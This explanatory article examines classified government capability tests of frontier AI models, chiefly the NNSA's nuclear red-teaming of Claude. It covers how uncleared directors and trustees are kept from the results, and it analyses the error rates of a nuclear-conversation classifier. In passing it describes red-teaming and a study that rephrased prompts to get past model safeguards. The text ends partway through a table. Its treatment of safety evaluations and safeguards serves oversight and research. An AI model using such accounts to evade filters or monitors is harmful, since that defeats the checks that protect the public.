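# Classified AI capability evaluations and corporate overseers without security clearances

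## What is a classified AI evaluation, and who oversees an AI company?

A classified AI evaluation is a test of an AI model's capabilities in which a government keeps some or all of the questions, methods, pass marks or results secret. The United States runs such tests on frontier models (the most capable ones companies have built) to learn whether they could help someone make a nuclear weapon or break into computer networks. An AI company's overseers are the directors, trustees, committee members, advisers and outside reviewers whose job is to check its conduct. Under US law, people who hold a classified finding can generally share it only with someone who has a suitable security clearance and needs the information for an authorised task. An overseer can therefore have real power over an AI company without knowing what the government has found out about its main product.

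According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for nuclear dangers in April 2024. Anthropic believed that no frontier model had been in a top secret environment before, and it did not disclose what the testers found. A body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), has the right to fill a majority of the seats on Anthropic's board. Suppose government testers find something serious in a later Claude model, the finding is classified, and a trustee is deciding whether to keep a director who approved that model's release. The trustee would want to know what the testers found, but if the trustee has no security clearance, nobody may lawfully tell them.

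### What a test consists of

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, here whether it could help someone cause mass harm. The simplest kind works like an exam, with specialists writing the questions and a reference answer to each for the grader. They also choose a method, which covers how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use, who does the grading, and whether the company's safeguards stay on. Testers turn the safeguards off to find out what the model knows, or leave them on to find out what a member of the public could get out of it. Someone also has to set a threshold, the score above which the model counts as dangerous enough to call for action. Then the testers run the model and get a result.

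Red-teaming is a looser kind of evaluation in which experts deliberately try to make the system produce dangerous output, changing their approach as they go. They report which attempts worked and how bad the output was, but may not give a score. In the NNSA's red-teaming of Claude, nuclear specialists looked for ways a user could misuse the model.

A government can keep each part of a test secret separately, and the reasons differ from part to part.

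| Part | What its release could give away |
|---|---|
| Questions | Which problems a weapon-builder or attacker finds hard |
| Reference answers | The dangerous information itself |
| Method | How the testers work, and how a developer could prepare a model to pass |
| Threshold | How much capability the government considers alarming |
| Result | Which model is worth stealing or misusing, and for what |
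| Fact of the test | The agency's interest in a particular model or company |

Grading a model's answers can also create sensitive information. A commercial model may write a paragraph about weapon design that is partly right and partly invented, and a reader without expert knowledge cannot tell which part is which. If a government specialist marks a sentence as correct, anyone who sees the mark learns that the sentence is true. The specialist's marks can therefore be more sensitive than the text, even though anyone with an account might have produced the text.

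In the NNSA case, the public learned that the test was happening, which agency ran it, roughly when, and that it covered Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The result stayed private. The government divides public from secret information differently for cyber capabilities. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register (2026), requires officials to build a "classified benchmarking process" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The test's existence is public, but how it works is secret, and officials share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense (2026) took this to mean that developers may or may not learn how their own models did. If a developer did not learn its results,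 its management would be as uninformed as its trustees.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

The US government classifies information at three levels. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, defines them by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential information, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some programmes restrict access further, so even people with the highest clearance see only the compartments to which an agency has admitted them.

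A classification level applies to a piece of information and need not cover a whole project. Claude ran in a top secret environment, which means the computers there could hold material up to that level. Possibly nothing the NNSA learned was Top Secret, and some findings from the work may not have been classified.

To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a need to know. A clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that the person is eligible to see material up to a given level. A company can request a clearance for someone but cannot grant one. Need to know means that the person requires the particular information for an authorised task. A retired general with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to browse nuclear test results, and the same is largely true of a company director who holds a clearance from an earlier career.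 Nuclear-weapon information has its own legal category, Restricted Data. The company itself also needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified work.

Some unclassified information is still controlled, meaning that a law, regulation or government-wide policy limits who may have it. Certain details about the security of nuclear facilities are an example. Recipients don't need a clearance, but they need a lawful government purpose and have to follow handling rules. An agency that wants to share controlled information with a trustee can usually do so with permission and an agreement. To share a classified finding, it must first make the trustee eligible, which can take months and may fail. Public statements often don't distinguish between controlled and classified information. Axios wrote that the NNSA findings went undisclosed because of the "sensitive nature" of the testing, which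 could mean that the material was classified, controlled or merely delicate.

### Who oversees an AI company

A corporation's board of directors is legally responsible for the company. The board chooses and supervises the chief executive and other leaders who run the company day to day, and it can require its approval for decisions as major as releasing a new model. In most companies, the stockholders elect the directors. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the stockholders' financial interests.

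Anthropic's board has seven seats. Writing on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, listed who filled them on 7 October 2026, shortly before the company filed to sell shares to the public:

- Dario Amodei (the chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (the president), elected by common stockholders
- Yasmin Razavi, elected by preferred stockholders
- Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, elected by the LTBT, which also had one vacant seat to fill

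Anthropic described the LTBT in 2023 as an independent body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, whose main power is to elect and remove directors. The LTBT makes no decisions about models, but one purpose Anthropic gave for it was to make sure the leadership has reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. When Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic said that trustees choose directors and advise the board and leadership on the benefits and risks of advanced AI. The existing trustees pick new ones in consultation with the company.

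*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists four trustees as of 21 October 2026. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, filled one of two open seats in October. The other had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive. Kahn does not say whether any of the trustees has a security clearance. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence, and Fontaine has spent his career on national security, so it would be unsurprising if either had one, but a clearance alone would not entitle them to see a classified evaluation of Claude.

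The extent of the trust's power is partly unclear because its governing agreement is not public. According to a Wall Street Journal report, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust fills four of the seven board seats and can block important company decisions. In 2023, Anthropic described a narrower right to receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, does confirm that the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. It also describes a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. After reading the full filing, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026)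 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that's right, trustees who acted on a classified warning might need the support of people who could not lawfully be told the reason for the action.

OpenAI's main safety check is a board committee. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee that covers both. At first the committee could only make recommendations. In September 2024 it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay launches until its concerns were addressed, according to Fortune (2024). A year later, Fortune (2025) described it as a panel of four that could halt a release it found unsafe. This power is more direct than that of Anthropic's LTBT, whose trustees can respond to a release they dislike by replacing directors, probably after the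 fact. Because the OpenAI committee can stop a release itself, a missing finding could affect its decision at once.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Its members in 2024 included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA. More recently, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was one of the LTBT's first trustees, would join its board and the committee, and sit as a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, and has worked there on evaluating capabilities that bear on national security. According to the announcement, he will recuse himself in his government role from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so he should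 not have current government test results to share with the committee.

Advisory councils have expertise but no formal power. In August 2025, Anthropic set up a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven former senators and senior defence, intelligence and energy officials (Anthropic, 2025). Many of them will have handled classified material in office. Their task is mainly to help find uses for AI in US security work, deepen partnerships with government and support industry standards. They cannot elect directors or block company decisions. The people around a company who know most about classified information may therefore have the least authority over its models.

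Outside reviewers are people or organisations that a company asks to test a model or critique its risk assessments. Some work from documents, and others get direct access to the model or work inside the company. Their influence depends on what they write and who reads it. A reviewer who has not seen a classified result can still judge the reasoning in a risk assessment, but cannot tell whether that result would have changed the conclusion.

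### Why these tests are secret, and other reasons for silence

Testing what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons tends to involve secrets, because an examiner has to know the right answer to judge whether the model's answer is dangerous, and the right answer is often classified. Anthropic gave this as its reason for turning to the NNSA, noting that the sensitivity of nuclear-weapon information makes the risk hard for a private company to assess alone.

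Computer security is different, since much of the knowledge is public and private firms employ many of the best specialists. A company can build a demanding cyber test without any government secrets. The case for classifying a government benchmark is probably that it would reveal software flaws that agencies know of and have not reported, the kinds of target they worry about, and the point at which they start to worry. Critics doubt that this justifies so much secrecy. A commentary in Tech Policy Press on the 2026 order asked who gets to learn the evaluations' results, and argued that an opaque system would weaken public trust at home and abroad.

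A company may withhold a finding from an overseer for reasons other than classification. Publishing the finding might be hazardous, for instance if it is a reliable way around a model's safeguards. The company might also have a commercial motive, such as denying rivals a useful detail or avoiding embarrassment before a share sale. In both cases management can still show the finding to a director or trustee in confidence, and if management refuses, the board can press the point or replace them. If the finding is classified, executives need the government's permission to discuss it with the board, even if they want to tell the board everything and the board is entitled to ask.

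## What did the US nuclear agency's tests of Claude produce, and what is public?

One publicly known product of the NNSA's tests of Claude is a filter meant to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published figures for how well the filter sorted a set of made-up conversations. The NNSA's findings about Claude itself remain secret, and it is unclear whether the tests continued after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

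### The tests up to the end of 2025

The work started in April 2024 as a pilot on Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Axios reported that it would run through February 2025. Anthropic prepared Claude through its partnership with Amazon Web Services, which sells government customers computing on Top Secret servers. The Department of Energy already had such servers, according to the WIRED article *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025).

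The servers mattered because a nuclear specialist's questions can be as secret as the answers. On the ordinary commercial service, questions go to computers outside the government's control. A copy of the model inside a Top Secret cloud let the specialists ask whatever they needed to, but presumably few people at Anthropic, if any, could read the transcripts. Some Anthropic staff do have clearances. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit against the Department of War (the Pentagon) and other agencies, the company wrote that the government had consistently granted clearances to staff who needed them for classified work. That doesn't establish that any of them saw the nuclear results.

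Six months into the pilot, President Biden made such testing a standing duty. A national security memorandum from the White House (2024) divided the testing of frontier models between two departments. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, would lead unclassified testing for cyber, biological, chemical and other dangers. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk, acting mainly through the NNSA. Companies would take part voluntarily. The memorandum gave the department a timetable:

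- Within 120 days, or by late February 2025, it was to seek to develop the capability for rapid, systematic testing, on infrastructure that could run both classified and unclassified tests and could use Restricted Data.
- Within 180 days, it was to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days from the time the NNSA received the model. It would test the model largely as it came and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training) that might make it more capable.
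- Within 270 days, or by July 2025, and at least once a year after that, it was to send the President an assessment. This would summarise the findings on each model, recommend whether anyone needed to take corrective action, and judge whether the test methods were good enough.

Almost all the intended readers of these results were inside the government. The annual assessment went to the President through the national security adviser. Agencies also had to give their results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as the rules on classified information allowed. If any agency decided that a model could do significant harm to public safety, the institute would be the main channel for telling the developer. Anthropic could therefore learn of a serious nuclear finding, though the memorandum set no minimum level of detail. There was no separate channel for telling Anthropic's directors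 or trustees, who would have depended on whichever employee the government chose to tell.

How much of this happened is only partly documented. The day after the memorandum came out, the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) confirmed that the NNSA would lead nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole government. In August 2025, Anthropic described a year of NNSA red-teaming in a secure environment and wrote that the evaluations were continuing. Two months later Marina Favaro, who runs the company's national security policy work, told Gault that the NNSA had since red-teamed successive Claude models. So the agency very probably tested a model newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but neither side named the later models in these accounts, so saying that the NNSA tested any particular one would be a guess.

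The NNSA also seems to have been short of equipment. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, an undated description of a $28.4 million federal award to the agency, gives "limited AI development infrastructure" as one reason the agency could not rapidly evaluate models for nuclear threats. The money also covers wildfire monitoring and radiological emergency tools. Even if the 2024 memorandum's deadlines were met, the NNSA's ability to evaluate models was probably still limited when it applied for the award.

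### Did the testing survive 2026?

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to drop restrictions on the military's use of Claude for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Agencies had six months to phase it out. When Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, asked the nuclear agency what it would do, a spokesperson replied that the Department of Energy was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". This appears to be the agency's latest public statement on the subject.

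It is unclear whether red-teaming Claude counts as using Anthropic's technology in the sense the President meant. On a plain reading it does, since government staff type questions into the product. But an agency that tests a model for danger isn't buying it to do a job, and the 2024 memorandum had treated safety testing and testing for procurement as separate activities. The government has a reason to know whether Claude could help someone build a weapon, even if no official uses it for office work. The department's review may have taken that view. Anthropic sued on 9 March and named the Department of Energy as a defendant, but noted that its own staff still had their clearances. Its examples of agencies that had already cut ties included the Treasury and the General Services Administration, but not the Department of Energy.

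In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum, along with its timetable and yearly assessment for the President. The new memorandum is mostly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster, and its public text doesn't direct any agency to test models for nuclear risk. This removed an instruction to test but didn't forbid testing. The Department of Energy kept whatever authority it has under other laws, and a classified annex, due within 90 days, may address such testing.

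The memorandum also orders the heads of certain agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to stop the military from using an AI system the military depends on. The agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements", and they report each exception to two White House officials. If the government counts Anthropic among these companies, a test of Claude could in principle continue under an exception without the public knowing.

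At least some sensitive testing with Anthropic continued elsewhere in the government. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, cited an unnamed official who said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had worked together to test the company's Mythos model on highly secure government systems. The official said that Mythos identified vulnerabilities within hours, which does not mean that it exploited them in that time. Other agencies ran these tests of hacking ability under an Anthropic initiative called Project Glasswing. The tests suggest that the dispute did not end all such cooperation, but they are weak evidence about the nuclear programme, where the NNSA could have stopped testing in March, paused it, or continued throughout.

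### What has anyone said about the results?

Very little is public. Anthropic did not publish the pilot's findings, though it told Axios in November 2024 that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In its May 2025 system card, a safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations and that the agency gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear information. The August 2025 announcement described how the two organisations built the filter but gave no score or danger rating for any Claude model.

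NNSA officials have been no more specific. Wendin Smith, who was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation at the NNSA, told Axios that the agency's expertise made it "uniquely situated" to do this kind of evaluation. Smith also said that testing whether AI could generate nuclear or radiological risks was a matter of national security. Smith's later comments to Gault were also about the agency's expertise and mission.

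These statements don't show whether the NNSA's specialists ever got useful help from Claude, whether they tested it with its safeguards switched off, whether newer models did better than older ones, or whether any finding affected a release. The system card suggests that much of this is unknown even inside Anthropic. If the NNSA passes on only high-level metrics, a trustee with complete access to the company's files would find those metrics but not the evidence behind them.

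It is reasonable to infer that at least some of the results are classified, though the Top Secret setting alone doesn't establish this. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement mentions that the NNSA had to keep "certain information classified", without specifying which. The best evidence is probably that the NNSA had to write its list of warning signs for the filter at a level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. This would hardly have been worth mentioning if the staff could already see everything behind the list.

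### From secret findings to a filter

The filter is a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. Anthropic and the NNSA built it with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The NNSA could not share its classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations with the NNSA, so they had to work around both limits.

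They went about it as follows:

1. After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
2. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier.
3. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of synthetic ones. Each came with an expected label, concerning or benign.
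4. Anthropic ran the synthetic prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

The list is the most interesting part for oversight because the NNSA used what it had learned in a secret setting to make something that people without clearances could use. Favaro told Gault that the list is controlled but not classified, so technical staff at Anthropic and other companies can work with it, though the public cannot read it. The agency was evidently able to rewrite part of its knowledge for a wider audience when it wanted that audience to act on it. In this case it wanted Anthropic to build a filter, and for that Anthropic needed to know what a suspicious conversation looks like, but not how Claude had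 performed.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The company also planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it founded with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so that competitors could copy it. A spokesperson said they could do so easily, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The forum has a group working on AI and nuclear risk, but according to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, it will release material only after expert review because publications on the subject could be hazardous. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell how many companies have adopted the classifier.

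### What the published figures mean

Anthropic reported that in preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop reported that the test used more than 300 prompts. The classifier therefore missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described that 5.2% as the share of harmless conversations that the tool flagged, and later printed a correction.

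Anthropic did not break the prompts down by type in its text, but the three percentages are enough to work it out. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, then 5.2% of p must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%, which gives p = 0.038 / 0.052, or about 73%. The smallest set of more than 300 prompts that reproduces all the published percentages has 312, which would divide roughly like this:

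| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning prompts (about 230) | about 220 | 12 |
| Benign prompts (about 80) | 0 | about 80 |

Eighty benign prompts aren't many for judging how often a filter raises false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing none in 80 tries is (1 − f) to the power of 80. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3.7%, so the test cannot exclude a rate of up to about 3.7% at the usual 95% level of confidence. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of benign conversations would have got through this test without a single false alarm about 45% of the time. The detection rate is uncertain too, and with around 230 concerning prompts the plausible range is roughly 91% to 97%. (All this assumes that the percentages describe the whole set. If Anthropic calculated them on only part of it, the uncertainty is larger.)

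Even a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce far more false alarms than real cases, because almost everyone who talks to Claude about nuclear matters has an innocent reason. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 1,000 nuclear conversations is concerning. Among 100,000 conversations, 100 would be concerning, and the filter would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so reviewers would go through ten or more false alarms for every real case. That may be workable if other software does the first round of review. Still, Anthropic was too confident in taking zero false positives to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

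The 96% accuracy figure is even less informative about real use, because accuracy depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that flagged everything would have scored about 73% on this set. In the illustration above, where one conversation in 1,000 is concerning, a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.9%.

The way the two organisations ran the test probably made the results look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. They refined the classifier over several cycles of testing and feedback, and if the final figures come from prompts that had already guided those refinements, the classifier had in effect been tuned on its own test. Anthropic also generated most of the prompts itself, starting from the NNSA's examples, and acknowledged that they were clear cases of harmful or benign exchanges, whereas someone actually building a weapon would have good reason to keep their purpose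 unclear.

In live use, the classifier raised false alarms during a period of news about the Middle East, flagging conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic caught these errors with a second tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to recognise them as harmless. There was also some evidence that the classifier worked, because it flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Neither observation gives an error rate. Missed conversations are particularly hard to count because nobody reviews conversations that were not flagged.

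The test compared the classifier's labels with the expected ones, so these figures measure how well it recognises a certain kind of conversation, not how dangerous Claude is. The classifier could have detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts whether Claude answered them with nonsense or like an experienced weapon designer. The figures are useful to an overseer who already knows how capable the model is, because a filter that misses one concerning conversation in nineteen may be more than enough when the model knows little, but inadequate if the model could make a real difference. An overseer without a clearance knows the miss rate but can only guess at the model's capability.

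### The critics and the replies

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the exercise proves little. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an extract from Gault's article, reports Khlaaf's view that the promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon is "both a magic trick and security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the NNSA's specialists had nothing to find and the classifier has nothing to protect.

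Khlaaf told Gault in the interview that if the specialists questioned a model trained without sensitive nuclear material and found nothing, the result might only reflect that gap in the training data. It would not show that their questions had been thorough. Khlaaf considered this a poor basis for a list of risk indicators, and also objected to the idea of lightly regulated private companies gaining access to sensitive national security information.

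An Anthropic spokesperson replied that much of the company's safety work consists of building systems early to identify and reduce risks that may come later, and gave the classifier as an example. Smith, speaking for the NNSA, said the agency's knowledge of nuclear and radiological security put it in a good position to help with such tools. Anthropic's reply is a fair defence of building the filter before it is needed, but neither reply addresses Khlaaf's point that a reassuring test result might mean very little. Neither organisation has publicly claimed that the result was reassuring.

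The weakest part of Khlaaf's case is probably the assumption that a model must have read a secret to help with it. Much information about nuclear weapons is scattered through open literature, and a model might help by collecting and connecting it. The 2024 White House memorandum expressed a similar concern about government secrets in general, noting that AI systems had already drawn "previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised data. The Mythos tests that Finley reported also cast doubt on the assumption, because that model found weaknesses in classified systems that it had presumably never seen in training. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, though, because a model can't test a weapon design the way it can probe a computer system and learn at once whether an idea works.

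Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, told Gault in October 2025 that the concern deserved to be taken seriously. Stephenson said that models at the time were not very worrying in most cases, but that nobody knew what they would be able to do in five years. Stephenson could also see how a model might help someone by combining information from many separate physics papers. Models have become much more capable since then.

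Stephenson's main criticism was that Anthropic should explain in more detail which risk it is worried about, such as who the dangerous user would be and which obstacle Claude might help that person overcome. Stephenson welcomed the cooperation between companies and the government, but pointed out that secrecy requires everyone else to place a lot of trust in the people who decide what the classifier looks for. This criticism seems right, and it's more practical than Khlaaf's. Anthropic could probably say whether it is worried about a lone amateur or a state with a weapons programme without revealing anything secret, and the answer would greatly affect how a trustee should interpret the miss rate.

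The type of user matters partly because a nuclear weapon requires more than knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) argues that physical barriers and long-established security arrangements substantially reduce the risks that frontier AI poses to nuclear materials and facilities, which is less true of biology or computer security. The forum represents the companies that build the models, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a chatbot clearly cannot supply enriched uranium. A lone amateur with excellent advice would still lack the material. A government that already has the material but lacks some expertise might gain much more from the same advice, and it could also avoid a filter more easily, for example by running a model on its own computers.

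## What can a company learn about nuclear risk without classified information?

Without classified information, a company can find out whether its model answers dangerous nuclear questions and whether it helps people plan to smuggle nuclear material. But it cannot reliably find out whether the model's advice on making a weapon is correct. An uncleared overseer can read all the published evidence, but there isn't much of it, and most research on AI and mass-casualty weapons is about biology.

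### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has one paragraph on radiological and nuclear risks, in which Anthropic wrote that it runs no internal tests for these risks and relies on the NNSA. Yet its threshold for stronger safeguards was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

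The same card shows how much a company can publish when it runs the tests itself. In a trial on biological weapons, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan, either with the internet alone or with Claude as well. The average score was 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that anything up to 2.8 was acceptable, but it considered this result too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. An overseer could object that the groups were small or ask where the 2.8 came from, but could not question the nuclear results in this way because the card gives no figures for them.

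Anthropic has since published even less. In February 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading that included radiological and nuclear risks. On 24 February, the company dropped both when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic gave no reason, and suggested that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to result in catastrophe. President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology came three days later, so it can't have been the cause.

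The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and no separate one for nuclear weapons. Another threshold covers AI that could automate research in fields such as weapons development, but Anthropic currently tests for this only in AI research. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes its weapons tests as chemical and biological. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no nuclear or radiological section.

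An overseer relying on the cards would have learned less about nuclear risk in September 2026 than in May 2025, although the models had become much more capable. That doesn't prove that Anthropic has stopped assessing the risk. The NNSA may still be testing Claude, and Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties.

OpenAI tested o1, its December 2024 model, without using US classified information or Restricted Data. It wrote in the *o1 system card* (2024) that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. From what it could test, OpenAI believed that o1 with its safeguards on could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but it said that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Department of Energy. Neither this assessment nor its stated limits necessarily apply to OpenAI's far stronger models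 of 2026. The subject may also have become less of a priority. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared company frameworks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and recorded that OpenAI's 2025 framework had downgraded part of the range of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes testing by an outside group. The testers asked single questions about every stage of a possible attack, then held longer conversations on the most dangerous topics. They judged the answers accurate but not detailed enough to act on. They did not measure how much better a person would do with the model than without it. A tester has to know which details are necessary to judge whether an answer lacks them, so if these testers knew only the open literature, they may have been least reliable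 on this point.

### Two open studies

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, also ran the largest open study that includes nuclear risk. They wanted to measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone beyond what public tools already provide. Of the ten earlier human studies they list, nine were wholly or mainly about biology. Theirs covered all four weapon types, with 527 non-experts writing attack plans. The nuclear part had 135 participants, none of whom had taken more than two courses in nuclear science:

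- 44 planned with an ordinary search engine.
- 46 planned with an unreleased AI model.
- 45 planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second.

Experts then scored each plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had helped. The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring range. The improvement also had to appear both when the model helped write a plan from scratch and when it helped revise one.

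Participants in the nuclear scenario played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire material for a single weapon and move it across a border. They did not have to design a weapon. A separate scenario covered radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion.

| | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 120 |
| Material uplift | No | Yes |
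| Share of cases in which experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level | 26% | 68% |
| Estimated chance that a model-assisted plan would deliver the material or weapon | 8% | 23% |
| Benchmark from past cases | 17% | 7% |

After the radiological result, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters, and the model was below the thresholds in a repeat test. Amazon deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable finding about its own model.

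The nuclear result is only partly reassuring. "No material uplift" is a weaker finding than no uplift. A study comparing 46 people with the model to 89 without it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about half a standard deviation or more. The researchers also corrected for the number of comparisons, which makes small effects even easier to miss. In addition, participants had only ten hours over two days, while a real smuggler could take months.

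The 17% benchmark is also uncertain. It comes from 23 known thefts or illicit transfers of dangerous nuclear material. The material was recovered in 19 of them. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 39%. The 8% is an average of expert guesses, since nobody carried out the plans.

The other study measured something simpler, whether models would answer at all. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025), Kumar, Birur and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI tested ten commercial models with 200 prompts of their own, a quarter of them about nuclear weapons. They asked each question directly and in two forms meant to get past safeguards, which produced 1,500 nuclear responses. They also used 180 prompts from an existing benchmark. Two raters labelled each response safe or unsafe.

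The median rate of unsafe responses was 55.1% for nuclear prompts, the lowest of the four weapon types, and 71.3% for chemical prompts, the highest. Across all four types, the rates ran from 2% for Claude Opus 4 at its best to 96% for a small Mistral model at its worst. These figures help in judging safeguards, at least those of 2025, but they don't measure how dangerous the answers were. A response can be unsafe in intent and still be wrong, or be correct but no more useful than an encyclopaedia.

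### Grading without the secret answers

Neither study measured whether a model can give correct advice on designing a nuclear weapon. This is hard to measure in open research. Questions with public answers mostly test textbook knowledge, so a model trained on the textbooks will score well without being more useful to a weapon-builder than the textbooks are. A more informative test would ask about problems that the open literature leaves unsolved, but grading it requires reference answers that may be secret.

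A company can't easily get around this by writing its own reference answers. Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), this includes data from private research, so new private work on developing atomic weapons would be secret from the start. A physicist who worked out a reliable set of answers for a company might therefore be creating Restricted Data.

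The alternative is to rely on the graders' own expertise, which may be in a neighbouring field. In the Amazon study, decades of technical work at a nuclear reactor qualified someone as a technical expert on the nuclear plans. Such a person may well be able to judge a plan for handling nuclear material, but not necessarily an answer about weapon design.

A grader without the reference answers can fail to recognise a correct and dangerous answer, or accept a wrong one because it sounds plausible. Similar mistakes occur in biology, where the answers are not usually state secrets. Anthropic acknowledged in its September 2026 card that the automatic scoring of one virology test may reject some valid approaches and pass some that would not work.

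A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share q of a model's answers are correct and dangerous. The grader recognises a share s of those, and wrongly marks a share f of the remaining answers as dangerous. The measured score m is then:

m = s × q + f × (1 − q)

Here are two invented cases:

| | True rate (q) | Recognised (s) | Wrongly marked (f) | Measured score (m) |
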